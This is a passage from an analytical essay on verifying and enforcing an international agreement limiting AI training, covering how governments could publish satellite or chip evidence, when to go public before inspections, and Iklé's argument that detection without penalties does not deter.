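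Public research of this kind helps governments protect their secrets in two ways. Korda writes that diplomats find it easier to talk to their counterparts when they can cite independent estimates without revealing anything classified. And an agency that has learned of a site from a spy can publish a commercial photograph of it instead of the spy's report, much as Stevenson's pictures drew attention away from Penkovsky. Such images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But a photograph hides the source less well when the site is an ordinary warehouse rather than a missile base, because the host may wonder why anyone would pick out that warehouse from thousands of others.

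The silos also had a distinctive shape, which a hidden datacenter may not. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because they show little about the number or type of chips. The Federation of American Scientists accepts this but still finds the images useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. Although a published photograph could persuade people that a large, energy-intensive building exists, a sceptic could still doubt that the building breaks a compute limit.

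Evidence about the chips is more convincing but usually reveals more about its source. The host may be able to trace an invoice to the clerk who copied it, or a photograph of the server racks to the technician who took it. A manufacturer's sales records are an exception because the host already knows that the manufacturer has them. An agency could therefore publish the serial numbers of 5,000 missing chips without revealing much about its sources. The serial numbers would not show that the chips were in the building, but if the photograph were published too, the host would have both the missing chips and the server racks to explain.

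Other governments would then want to know whether the host had declared the site, and most would have to rely on the Technical Body to find out. To show what the chips were computing, the accuser would probably need an intercepted message or a source inside, the kind of evidence agencies least like to publish. Public accusations are therefore likely to be about undeclared clusters, even when the real worry is prohibited training. That is a good reason to make an undeclared cluster itself a violation, just as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty made it a violation to build certain radars in the wrong place.

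Public evidence can also be false. Korda warns about careless analysts, manipulated satellite images and AI-generated fakes. A government could reduce suspicion of forgery by publishing an image's coordinates and date, so that others could buy pictures of the same place from a different company. This would help protect against doctored images, but analysts could still misinterpret genuine ones.

### Disclosure before an inspection

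Publicity can make it harder for a state to refuse inspectors. It can also give the state time to hide the evidence, or make admitting them look like surrender. The earlier model, in which a host admits inspectors if refusing would be worse for it, can include all three effects.

In the earlier illustration, where few secrets were at risk and evidence was hard to remove, an innocent host admitted the inspectors and a guilty one refused. Now suppose the accuser goes public before making its request. Refusing would then look worse, so the host's loss from refusing rises from 10 to 15 (all numbers here are invented). The harm that even an innocent host suffers from admitting inspectors (*E*) also rises, from 6 to 8, because the host doesn't want to be seen giving way. A guilty host loses another 40 if inspectors find the violation, which happens with probability *d*.

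| Situation after the accusation (illustration) | Cost of admitting inspectors if innocent | Cost if guilty | Cost of refusing | Who admits them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host has time to empty the building (*d* = 10%) | 8 | 12 | 15 | Both |
| Monitors already watch the exits (*d* = 50%) | 8 | 28 | 15 | Only an innocent host |
| Giving way has become humiliating (*E* = 16, *d* = 50%) | 16 | 36 | 15 | Neither |

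In the first situation, the accuser gets its inspection, but even if the host is guilty, inspectors will find nothing nine times out of ten, and the empty building would embarrass the accuser. The second situation is far better, because either the host opens an intact building or its refusal counts against it.

Past responses to exposure include admitting inspectors, refusing them and removing the evidence. Iran, which could not have moved a plant built inside a mountain, let inspectors into Fordow about a month after the announcement. North Korea refused inspection in 1993 after the IAEA showed its Board satellite images of the suspected sites. The Serbian leaders who learned of the German photographs removed the evidence from the graves. A datacenter is more like the graves than Fordow, because a host could move the chips in hours or days.

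An accuser that wants an inspection should therefore normally go to the international body first and keep the exact location from the host for as long as possible, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. It can go public once someone is watching the site's exits or the host has refused an inspection. Early publicity makes more sense when the evidence can't be moved, when the host already knows of the suspicion, or when a dangerous training run is so close to completion that disrupting it matters more than proving it. In that last case, publicity could help even if the host emptied the data hall, because it would have to switch off its chips for a while to move them.

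### Iklé's question: what follows detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought governments paid too much attention to catching violators and too little to how they would respond. In *After Detection*, Iklé (1961) argued that detection alone doesn't deter, because a government tempted to cheat cares about what it would lose once others knew. If it expects them only to protest, it can cheat even though it is sure to be caught. He doubted that world opinion would be much of a penalty. He also thought the injured countries might look for reasons not to respond, because responding is expensive and the evidence is rarely beyond dispute.

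His argument applies especially to AI training, because a violator can keep its trained model after others have found out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prohibited model is worth 10 to the state that trains it and that detection comes too late to take it away. If the penalty is *L* and the chance of detection is *q*, the state expects to gain by cheating whenever 10 > *qL*. Better satellites can raise *q* but not *L*. With a penalty of 3, such as some public embarrassment, the state gains by cheating even if detection is certain. With a penalty of 40, a chance of detection above 25 percent is enough to deter it.

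The draft AI agreement would let members restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council if an explanation or a challenge inspection didn't settle the concern. As a last resort, a state could sabotage a project aimed at superintelligence, seize its chips or destroy its datacenter by force. Except in an emergency, it would have to try the milder measures first.

A state that used force would also have to publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could delay the statement for security reasons but not avoid it. The state would therefore face the disclosure dilemma again at the worst moment, when other nuclear-armed states were deciding whether the attack was justified and the evidence might still expose a source inside the project.

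These penalties would hurt smaller states most. Scher and colleagues expect that members could receive benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, which the coalition could presumably withdraw from a violator. But the United States and China own most of that infrastructure and can veto Security Council sanctions. Each could still restrict trade with the other, but they have done that for years without an agreement, so the threat of further restrictions might not deter either of them.

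The other countries' remaining option short of force would be to leave the agreement and resume training. The United States left the INF Treaty over Russia's 9M729 missile. The prospect of withdrawal could deter a state that feared losing a renewed race. But ending the agreement would also free the violator from the limit, and resuming training would not protect anyone if the danger is an AI system that nobody can control.
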